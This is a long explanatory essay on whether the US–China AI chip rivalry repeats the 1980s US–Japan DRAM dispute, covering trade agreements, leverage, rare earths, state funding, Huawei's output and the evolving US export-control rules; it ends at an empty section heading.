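# Why critics say the US–China AI chip contest is not a repeat of the US–Japan chip rivalry

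## What happened in the US–Japan chip dispute, and what do people infer from it about China?

The US–Japan chip dispute was a trade conflict of the 1980s and early 1990s between the United States, which had invented the semiconductor industry, and Japan, whose electronics firms were overtaking their American rivals. It centred on DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard memory chip in computers. American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of dumping (selling abroad below cost or below the home price) and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. The two governments settled the case in the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986, quarrelled over its terms and renegotiated it in 1991. During the 1990s, Japan's chip industry declined and the American industry recovered.

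Many writers now use this history to predict how the United States will fare against China over AI chips, the processors built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips through export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Officials said they wanted to cut off the chips behind China's military modernisation and surveillance (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). Some people in both China and the West think the Japanese case is a useful guide to the Chinese one, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Critics of the comparison think the two cases differ too much for these lessons to apply to China.

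### From the DRAM market to the negotiating table

*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) is the standard account of the dispute. Its author, Douglas Irwin, is an economist who served on the staff of President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87. He put the American share of the world DRAM market at 70% in 1978 and 20% in 1986, while Japan's share rose from under 30% to 75%. DRAMs suited a newcomer because the design was fairly simple and success depended on quality control in very large production runs. A DRAM from Hitachi also did the same job as one from Texas Instruments, so buyers chose on price, and every maker was tempted to cut prices in a weak market.

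In 1985, computer sales slowed and the memory-chip market shrank by 60%. Every American firm that sold DRAMs on the open market dropped out except Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho. Japanese firms also lost money and laid off workers. A US government working group later attributed three-quarters of the American companies' lost revenue that year to falling demand and a quarter to lost market share. Irwin cites this finding in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996) to argue against the idea that Japan had picked that year to ruin its competitors.

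In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, petitioned the US government under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices. Its evidence was circumstantial. American firms made 83% of chip sales in the United States and 55% in Europe but only 11% in Japan, though the SIA could not name a current Japanese rule that kept them out. Micron filed a dumping complaint the same month. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed another in September, and in December the Commerce Department took the unusual step of opening its own dumping case.

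In a dumping case, investigators estimate a fair price for a chip, including profit, and compare it with the American price. They announced a provisional gap averaging about 40% for the newer DRAMs. Irwin doubts that this proves sales at a loss, because the one Japanese firm that supplied verifiable profit data had earned more than 8% on an older type of DRAM in the first half of 1985. But the accuracy of the numbers mattered less than their legal effect, which was that steep duties would follow automatically unless Japan settled. In June 1986 an American negotiator said the cabinet was also ready to retaliate, which was apparently a bluff. Japan, which relied on the United States for its defence, gave way on most points shortly before midnight on 30 July.

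### How the 1986 agreement worked

Japanese chips sold to the United States had price floors. Each exporter reported its American sales and its production costs to the Commerce Department, which calculated a minimum price for that company every quarter, with lower minimums for companies with lower costs.

If price floors had applied only in the American market, American computer makers would have paid more for memory than their foreign rivals, and Japanese firms would have sent their cheap chips to other countries and undercut American chipmakers there. The SIA therefore insisted on covering third countries too, but the wording for them was looser. Japan undertook to "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices". The US government read this as a promise to stop dumping everywhere, but Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) later denied having made one.

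The remaining issue was access to Japan's own market. Several of Reagan's officials disliked governments fixing market shares, so the negotiators put the market-share figure in a secret side letter. In the letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would win "at least slightly above 20 percent" of chip sales in Japan within five years. Japan welcomed that prospect but did not guarantee it. Foreign firms held 8.5% of the market at the time.

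MITI now had to raise export prices but had no legal power to set them. It issued production forecasts, pressed firms to cut output and could delay export licences for those that refused. American free-traders had in effect asked Japan to form a cartel, but at first it did not raise prices everywhere. The Commerce Department had based the first price floors on old cost data, so the American price of one common DRAM nearly doubled by late September 1986, while chips stayed cheap in Asia. Irwin repeats stories of traders flying chips from Asia to Canada or Mexico and then driving them into the United States, with about 25,000 in a car boot.

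On 27 March 1987 Reagan announced tariffs of 100% on $300 million of Japanese imports, the first retaliation of this kind against Japan since the Second World War. They took effect in April and applied to computers, televisions and power tools. Officials assigned $135 million to continued dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market access. In his *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement*, Reagan offered to lift the tariffs once the dumping stopped and access improved. The threat led Japanese firms to begin following MITI's instructions. Washington removed the tariffs tied to dumping by November 1987 and kept the others until 1991.

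The price rules did not last. In 1988 a panel under GATT, the world trade treaty of the day, upheld a European complaint against the monitoring of third-country prices, and Japan ended the monitoring. Then IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem organised American computer makers against the price floors. The 1991 agreement dropped the floors and moved the 20% figure into the public text, described there as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". Almost nobody expected Japan to reach it, but the foreign share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. Irwin credits MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and the larger presence of American firms in Japan. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, in *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*, credits the buyers alone and recalls a purchasing manager in the car industry who complained of having to buy the chips even if they ended up in the ocean.

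### Who gained, and what brought Japan down

American computer makers paid for the agreement. The price of a 256K DRAM would normally have fallen, but it rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, because of a boom in computer sales and MITI's production cuts. Japanese exporters collected much of the difference. Market analysts put their 1988 profit on the next generation of DRAMs at $1.2 billion. Irwin reports a rough calculation that American chipmakers gained $260 million, foreign chipmakers gained $835 million, and buyers lost $1.2 billion.

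The agreement also helped Korean firms. It did not bind Samsung, Goldstar or Hyundai, and high prices sped their entry into the DRAM market. The American firms that had left the market did not return. Texas Instruments and Micron profited from staying, but a consortium meant to restart American DRAM production collapsed in January 1990 because it lacked money and committed customers. Intel and others focused on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Sales of that class of chip grew by more than 20% a year from 1988 to 1992, compared with about 7% for memory, and the profits were better.

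Japan's decline came later than we would expect if a trade deal had crushed its chip industry. Its share of the whole chip market peaked at 46% in 1988, according to Hutcheson's *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*. The share slipped slowly at first, then fell faster from 1992, and by 1994 it was back to its 1983 level. By 2021 it was 6%, compared with 54% for the United States and 22% for South Korea, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

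Tamura Tomoko, a Communist member of Japan's parliament, blamed the agreement for the industry's downfall, as Japan Press Weekly reported in *US pressure leads to downfall of Japan's semiconductor industry* (2022). The timing fits that view poorly, because Japan's share was still rising two years after the agreement, when the price floors were making its exporters rich, and the steep fall began after the floors had gone. A defender can plausibly reply that the damage came through Korean competition and so took time to appear, and Samsung had become the largest DRAM maker by the time Irwin wrote. Even so, the agreement would have sped up the Koreans' entry rather than caused it, and it is impossible to know by how much.

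Too much else happened in the same years to attribute the decline of Japan's chip industry to the dispute alone. Japan's property and stock bubble burst at the start of the 1990s. Other governments copied Japan's joint research projects, as the United States did with SEMATECH, a chip-manufacturing consortium that the Pentagon helped to fund. Japan's leading firms designed, made and sold their own chips, and in the 1990s they faced competitors that specialized in one of these steps, such as the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan lists this change of business model among the causes of decline. Branstetter (2024), in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*, also points to the shift of opportunity from hardware to software. American firms could exploit this shift by hiring software engineers from all over the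 world, and Japanese firms could not match them.

Economists are even more sceptical that the agreement revived the American industry. Irwin calls that belief a case of *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, the mistake of assuming that what came first was the cause. The agreement's price rules covered only memory chips, and American firms prospered by leaving the memory business under pressure from Japanese competition. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* credited private companies even for the later growth of foreign sales in Japan, the one thing the agreement had expressly set out to increase. Neither argument settles what happened to Japan, because the agreement could have hurt Japan without helping the United States. The Korean share of the market is a reason to think it may have.

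### Three lessons and four objections

With the causes this uncertain, people have been able to take three quite different lessons from the episode.

One inference people draw from the dispute is that American pressure can break a rival's chip industry. Zhang Monan, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, made this argument to Chinese readers in a 2018 Caixin Global article, *China Has to Learn From Past U.S. Trade War With Japan*. Zhang wrote that Washington was using the same tactics on China that it had used on Japan, and that the 1986 agreement was generally thought to have let South Korea and Taiwan overtake Japanese chipmakers. The lesson for Beijing was to own its core technologies before the same thing happened to China.

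Western economists and trade specialists more often conclude that pressure backfires and that innovation decides the outcome. Paul Nadeau, in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, argued that American innovation and the collapse of Japan's bubble turned the contest in America's favor, not the trade agreements. Branstetter largely agrees and wants Washington to admit far more foreign engineers, since he expects sanctions on China to have a limited and short-lived effect. Frey (2025), in *How America outcompeted Japan*, recalls that Silicon Valley seemed finished after American producers left the DRAM market. Wessner (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about policy in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepting that controls can delay China but denying that they can secure a lasting American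 lead.

The third lesson is that the alarm was overblown. An essay in Prospect, *US-China trade relations* (2019), recalls American congressmen smashing a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer outside the Capitol in 1987. It notes that fear of Japan peaked just as debt, wasted investment and a property bubble were undoing the Japanese economy. The Mercatus Center's *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse* matches each of today's complaints about China to an identical fear about Japan a generation earlier, though it grants that some of today's complaints have merit.

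Against all this the critics of the comparison bring four arguments:

- Japan depended on the United States and had little power to resist it, whereas China depends on it much less, as Alicia García-Herrero and Kohei Iwahara argued in Bruegel's *Will China's trade war with the US end like that of Japan*.
- The trade deals of the 1980s sought to change how Japan priced and bought chips, while today's export controls, in Branstetter's description, aim to hold back what China is able to make.
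- China has a larger economy than Japan had and backs its chip firms with what Wessner (2026), in *Computing Power and Competition*, called "truly massive public investment".
- AI chips matter to armies and to the most advanced AI in a way that DRAMs did not, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, puts recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the heart of the American debate over controls.

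All four differences are real, but a difference undermines a lesson from the US–Japan dispute only if the lesson depends on the feature that differs. Any two historical cases differ in many ways, and most of those differences do not affect a given inference.

Nobody disputes that the old quarrel was over memory chips and the new one is over processors. In Zhang's account, pressure broke Japan's chip industry because Korean and Taiwanese firms took its place. They could do so quickly in DRAMs because buyers could swap one maker's chip for another's without noticing a difference. AI chips are harder to swap, since developers write and tune their software for a particular maker's processors. This difference counts against Zhang's lesson unless someone shows another way for pressure to do the same damage. It does not affect the lesson about overblown alarm. Debt and a property bubble would have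 dragged Japan down whatever kind of chip it made, and if China has the same weaknesses, they do not depend on the kind of chip either.

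## Could China refuse what Japan accepted?

The 1986 agreement depended on Japan's cooperation, since MITI had to press Japanese exporters and chip buyers to comply. Critics of the comparison argue that Washington got this cooperation because Japan relied on American military protection and American customers, and that it has no such leverage over China.

### The argument from leverage

In their Bruegel article, García-Herrero and Iwahara call Japan an easy target. It had depended on the United States since the Second World War, so it had little to bargain with when Washington asked for changes well beyond chips. These included a much stronger yen and looser monetary policy to increase imports. García-Herrero and Iwahara expect China to refuse both, because a stronger renminbi would hurt its exporters and looser monetary policy could inflate an asset bubble like Japan's. They think any trade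 deal between the two countries will be temporary because China does not need American military protection.

In *Unlike Japan, China is Capable in Dealing with a US Trade War*, Wu (2018) notes that about 40% of Japan's exports went to the United States in the 1980s, compared with under 20% of China's in 2018. Wu, a researcher at the China Foundation for International Studies, adds that Japan was always the first to seek peace when a trade dispute threatened its alliance with the United States, whereas China has no such alliance to protect. A Chinese foreign-policy researcher and two economists writing for a European think tank therefore agree on the main point, though all three wrote during Trump's first trade war, before the contest over AI chips began. Some of Wu's supporting arguments look weaker now. For example, Wu expected World Trade Organization rules to restrain Washington, but they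 did not prevent the tariffs of April 2025.

Export shares also measure only one kind of dependence. China did not rely on the United States for protection and sold most of its exports elsewhere, but one of its largest technology companies depended on American chips. In April 2018, the month of Wu's article, the United States barred ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying them because it had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. According to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, ZTE's production stopped and the company was soon close to bankruptcy. It survived because Xi Jinping personally asked Trump to relent.

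CSIS, a Washington think tank, says China's chip strategy changed with this episode rather than with the export controls of October 2022. Beijing began to treat chips as a national security issue and also set out to make other countries depend on China. In April 2020 Xi told a party commission that making other countries more dependent on Chinese supply chains would let China deter them from cutting it off.

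### Rare earths and the American concessions

China used those means in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of the metals. In October it announced controls on five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used the same technique for chips.

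Xi and Trump then met in South Korea. China paused its October controls for a year, and the United States allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a fairly advanced AI chip, under certain conditions. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks Beijing forced Washington to retreat on both trade and export controls. In a speech reported in Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*, he called this the first time a country had used an export control to force another to open its market. When the United States imposed tariffs on Japan in 1987, Japan did more of what Washington wanted.

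The United States may have given up little with this concession, however. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* suggests that Washington could spare the H200 because Nvidia's newer B300 reportedly has more than twice its performance. Beijing also restricted the use of H200s inside China because it feared they would slow the move to Chinese chips. It is therefore hard to tell how much the concession was due to pressure and how much to the H200's age.

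The concession did not end the controls either. In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington announced new curbs on AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists them among the main threats to the truce. García-Herrero had expected China to withstand American pressure much better than Japan, but now said that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should "negotiate night and day", as China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported.

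China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but kept its strongest ones on hold. It had already extended the rare-earth pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). After the summit it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The seven licences from April 2025 stayed in force throughout. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) still thought Xi had gained more than Trump from their three summits that year.

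China can hurt the United States in ways that Japan never tried to, but it may lose leverage each time it does so. CSIS warns that countries which exploit their hold over chip supplies give their customers a reason to stop depending on them, and the same applies to rare earths. Vice President Vance has already called for a trading bloc of allies to break China's hold on critical minerals.

### How far Japan gave way

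Defenders of the comparison can reply that the alliance protected and constrained Japan less than this argument assumes. Reagan imposed tariffs on Japan in 1987 even though it was an ally. Kaufman reports in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that, before the agreement, the House of Representatives had voted 408 to 5 to urge retaliation if the talks failed. In 1986 the Reagan administration pressed Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics firm, to drop its purchase of Fairchild Semiconductor. Opponents of the sale said that Japanese ownership of a defence supplier might endanger national security, even though a French company already owned Fairchild.

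Japan was also good at delaying. Foreign chipmakers reached their 20% of its market only at the end of 1992, and Kaufman, writing in 1994, notes that their share had been just below 20% in every quarter since. By the time Japan met the target, its share of the world market had been falling for four years. This weakens the Bruegel article's argument that Beijing should never accept numerical import targets because they made Japan's chip firms less competitive.

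Japan even had a source of leverage comparable to China's rare earths. It made most of the world's memory chips, and by 1991 Nikon and Canon made 90% of wafer steppers, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The CIA and a Pentagon advisory board worried that American weapons would come to depend on Japanese electronics. But Japan relied on American forces for its defence, so it could hardly threaten to withhold parts for American missiles. The critics' argument is strongest here, because the alliance left Japan free to stall but made serious retaliation almost unthinkable.

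The argument that China can refuse defeats Zhang's version of the lesson that American pressure can break a rival's chip industry. That version relies on the 1986 agreement, which could help Japan's Asian competitors only because the Japanese government held up prices and cut production. China is very unlikely to do the same. But export controls take effect whether or not Beijing agrees, so the power to refuse protects China less than Wu supposed.

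### Is China's market really so much larger?

Japan's chip market was already as large as a rival's could reasonably be. Tech Monitor reported a study by the Electronic Industries Association of Japan that put Japan at 33.5% of world chip demand in 1989 and North America at 33.9%. China's share would set it apart from Japan only if it bought far more than a third of the world's chips.

The sums are much larger now. The same study expected Japan to buy $32.6 billion of chips in 1995, or 35.1% of the total, which implies a world market of about $93 billion. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's AI chip market alone could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is roughly $90 billion, about as much as the whole world was expected to spend on all chips in 1995, before adjusting for inflation.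 A Chinese chipmaker could therefore cover the huge fixed costs of design and manufacturing from sales at home, whereas Japan's firms earned much of their money abroad, where American price rules could apply to them. The larger market does not give China more bargaining power than Japan had, because American spending on chips has also grown enormously.

The difference between Japan's and China's economies as a whole is clearer. Japan had about half as many people as the United States and never had a larger economy. Kurt Campbell and Doshi, who both worked on Asia policy under Biden, argue in The Salt Lake Tribune's *America alone can’t match China. With allies, it just might* that once countries reach similar productivity, the ones with more people pull ahead, as the United States once overtook Britain. They say China's economy is nearly 30% larger than America's after adjusting for purchasing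 power, since many things are cheaper in China, and has twice the manufacturing capacity. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Doshi said that China's share of world manufacturing had risen from 6% to nearly 32% in about two decades, while the American share had halved to 15%.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Doshi has put China's shipbuilding capacity at about 200 times America's once and about 500 times another time. The choice of how to measure the two economies matters more. At market exchange rates, China's economy is still smaller than America's. Doshi prefers the figure adjusted for local prices because a government pays its soldiers and builds its roads at those prices. That is reasonable for a general comparison of power, but less so for chips, because China's chipmakers need foreign machines and materials that sell at world prices and that they cannot always get.

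China's size weakens the lesson that the alarm over Japan was overblown. Americans stopped worrying about Japan when its economy stalled, and China has some of the same problems. García-Herrero and Iwahara counted China's young population as an advantage over Japan, but Campbell and Doshi now list an ageing and shrinking population among its weaknesses, along with high debt and surplus industrial capacity. Yet a stagnant China would still have a far larger economy than Japan ever had. Doshi told ChinaTalk that a country can have serious economic trouble and still hold the strategic advantage in the years that matter. China may well repeat Japan's slump, but Americans would have less reason to be reassured than they did with Japan.

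Campbell and Doshi do not conclude that China will win. They want the United States to pool its markets and factories with those of its allies. Together, these countries would have more than twice China's economic output, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and Japan would be one of the largest members.

### State support in both periods

In Japan's best-known chip programme, which ran from 1976 to 1980, MITI's laboratories and rival Japanese firms jointly researched how to fit far more circuits onto each chip. The government also spent 150 billion yen to cushion its chipmakers while it removed import barriers, according to Kaufman. That was less than $1 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

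China has committed far more money. CSIS reports that its central government set up a national chip fund of $21 billion in 2014 and added $35 billion in 2019, and that local governments created 15 funds worth another $25 billion. A third national fund followed in 2024 with about $47 billion. Together, these funds total around $128 billion, not counting tax breaks and cheap loans.

The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. China's funds buy stakes in companies and may get some of the money back. Chipmaking has also become much more expensive. Kaufman put the price of a modern wafer stepper at $500,000, and the most advanced machines of that kind now cost well over $100 million. Even so, adjusting for these differences would not close the gap.

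The money also has a different purpose. Japan's joint research paid off partly because Japanese makers of calculators and other battery-powered goods needed low-power chips, a technology that American firms had neglected. Kaufman credits those customers more than foresight at MITI. After the ZTE affair, Beijing told its funds to finance replacements for foreign suppliers even where other investments would earn more. Chinese firms may therefore end up with products that wouldn't sell in an open market but that foreign governments can't cut off.

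Americans made similar complaints about Japan, and they had evidence. When MITI let Texas Instruments into Japan in 1964, it required the company to take a Japanese partner and license its patents, and warned that the company's market share would never exceed 10%. As late as the 1980s, MITI told chip users to choose the Japanese product whenever it was equal to a foreign one. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a similar recent instruction from Beijing, which told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

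The United States has also supported its own chipmakers. Military orders paid for much of the early industry, although commercial buyers mattered more by the 1980s. The Pentagon then supplied half of SEMATECH's budget, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. State support alone does not distinguish China from Japan or the United States, but the amount China has spent might, if it has built an industry that can do without foreign suppliers.

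### What China can make for itself

Sales figures suggest that China is moving towards supplying its own AI chips. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024 and has since told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from selling chips to Chinese data centres. Chinese suppliers took 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. Huawei, the largest of them, expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), its chairman, Eric Xu, said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. But Huawei won these customers after the US and Chinese governments had restricted Nvidia, its main competitor.

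Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips. Huawei's newest model does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Accounting for both the number of chips and their speed, Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei this year.

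Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is memory. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips, so the product at the centre of the 1980s dispute is now China's bottleneck. American export controls stop the leading suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, from selling their latest AI memory to China. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in, another 750,000 will use a slower type, and only 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China.

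The plans of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, show how tight supply is. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them to run its finished models. According to The Straits Times, it and other top Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training, which is more demanding.

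Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Huawei does not publish its capacity, so *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how much computing equipment the cooling units visible in satellite photographs could serve. It puts the total at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The chips are not purely Chinese either, since engineers who took a 910C apart found a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

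Japan's position in 1986 was nearly the opposite. It depended on the United States for its security, but its firms led the world in memory chips and were taking over the market for the machines that make them. American chipmakers complained that Japan sold too many chips too cheaply. Huawei, by contrast, recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, and in September 2026 it postponed selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

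This record partly supports the lesson that pressure backfires, since American restrictions gave Huawei customers and gave Beijing a reason to spend. It does not yet show that Chinese innovation can make up for the missing memory and machines. Japanese firms lost their export markets to Korean firms, but Huawei is unlikely to lose its home market to foreign competitors while Beijing keeps them out and buyers are waiting for chips. American pressure could therefore break China's chip industry only by cutting off what Chinese firms need to buy.

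## Are export controls a different kind of tool from the 1980s trade deals?

In 1986, the United States wanted Japanese firms to charge more for their chips and Japanese customers to buy more foreign ones. It did not try to cut off supplies to Japan's chip industry. Japan could win relief by complying, as it did when Reagan lifted some of his tariffs in 1987. The 1986 agreement ran for five years, after which the two governments had to decide whether to renew it.

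Export controls are a refusal to sell, and they have no end date. The current controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The rule lists no concession China could make to have the controls lifted. BIS said only that it would replace its own limits with multilateral ones if other countries agreed to them.

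The stated aim also leaves little room for a settlement. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler told companies that the United States had previously sought "relative" advantages over its competitors but would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. China could satisfy that aim only by falling further behind, whereas Japan could meet a price floor or a 20% target.

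### How the October 2022 rules work

In 2022, the rules required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two tests. For the first, BIS multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The result had to be 4,800 or more. For the second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once.

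BIS set the thresholds just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time. Nvidia (2021) lists the chip's speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992, which meets the first threshold. The chip's data-transfer rate is 600 gigabytes a second, which is exactly the second threshold. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for AI models in which many of the values are zero, but that figure doesn't count under the rule.

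The controls also cover the machines that make chips. Exporters need a licence to send any American tool or component to a Chinese factory that can make advanced chips. According to Kendler, advanced chips here means processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, DRAM at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Some machines that only American firms make need a licence for any Chinese factory, as do parts for Chinese companies trying to build such machines themselves.

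The rules also require American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States, to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese chip factory, even with goods that contain nothing American. An American engineer, for example, needs a licence to service a Dutch machine there.

Finally, American export controls cover goods that foreign companies make abroad. A chip from a Taiwanese factory falls under American law if its maker used certain American software or technology, or equipment derived from them. BIS applied a broader version of this rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. The 28 included supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

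BIS can still grant licences, but it reviews most applications under a presumption of denial. It promised to judge applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

### Closing the gaps

Nvidia soon designed a chip for China, the A800, that calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-transfer test, so a performance score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Export Compliance Daily explains that this would stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one.

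Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400 and stayed under both limits. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS took a further 18 months to publish a replacement, which came into force on 19 November 2026. Its most important part deals with remote access. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had until then held that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import.

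Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 2,400 A100s. The rule applies anywhere in the world and treats data centres that share their work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

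The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Contract chipmakers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced processor ordered by an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the new rule leaves fewer ways to show otherwise. BIS wants to prevent cases like Huawei's 910C, which contains a Taiwanese-made processor.

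Revisions since 2022 have made the controls much broader, but their purpose has hardly changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the newest rule as a way to stop people from evading the existing ones.

### Licences for sale

The difference between refusing to sell chips and bargaining over their sale seems less clear in Washington's dealings since 2025. In April of that year, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

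In December 2025 Trump offered a much better chip, the H200. It scores about 15,800 under the 2022 formula, more than three times the threshold. The government's share rose to 25%. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reported that, according to transcripts of a congressional hearing, officials had first proposed 50% and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had countered with 15%. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States, where the government charged the 25% as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains this route.

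Few H200s reached China. An American official said in mid-July 2026 that deliveries had begun in very small numbers (Caixin, *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%*, 2026). In August Beijing was admitting them case by case. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

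Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China in November, days after Huang stepped down and in the same week as the new rule. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter. If an H200 costs about $25,000, that is fewer than 100,000 chips, while the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000. The licences still exist, but as of early December 2026 Nvidia is not using them.

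The revenue share does not make the export controls a trade deal, because Nvidia paid it and China gave up nothing. It resembles a licence fee more than the 1986 agreement.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the controls to affiliates of companies on the Entity List. It suspended the rule for a year soon after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day China's pause on its rare-earth controls also ends. The matching dates strongly suggest an exchange. China has obtained a suspension of one part of the controls by threatening to withhold rare earths, even though the text of the controls may name no concession that would end them.

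Even so, the exchange has limits that the 1986 agreement did not have. Washington has traded away individual licences and one recent rule but has kept its restrictions on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking tools. It also issued the November 2026 rule just before a summit, when a government that treated controls mainly as leverage would have had good reason to wait.

Market access was also a problem with the H200, as it was in the 1980s, because China let in few of the chips that the United States had licensed. This time, though, the United States is unsure whether it wants the sales.

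### Who asked for the measures

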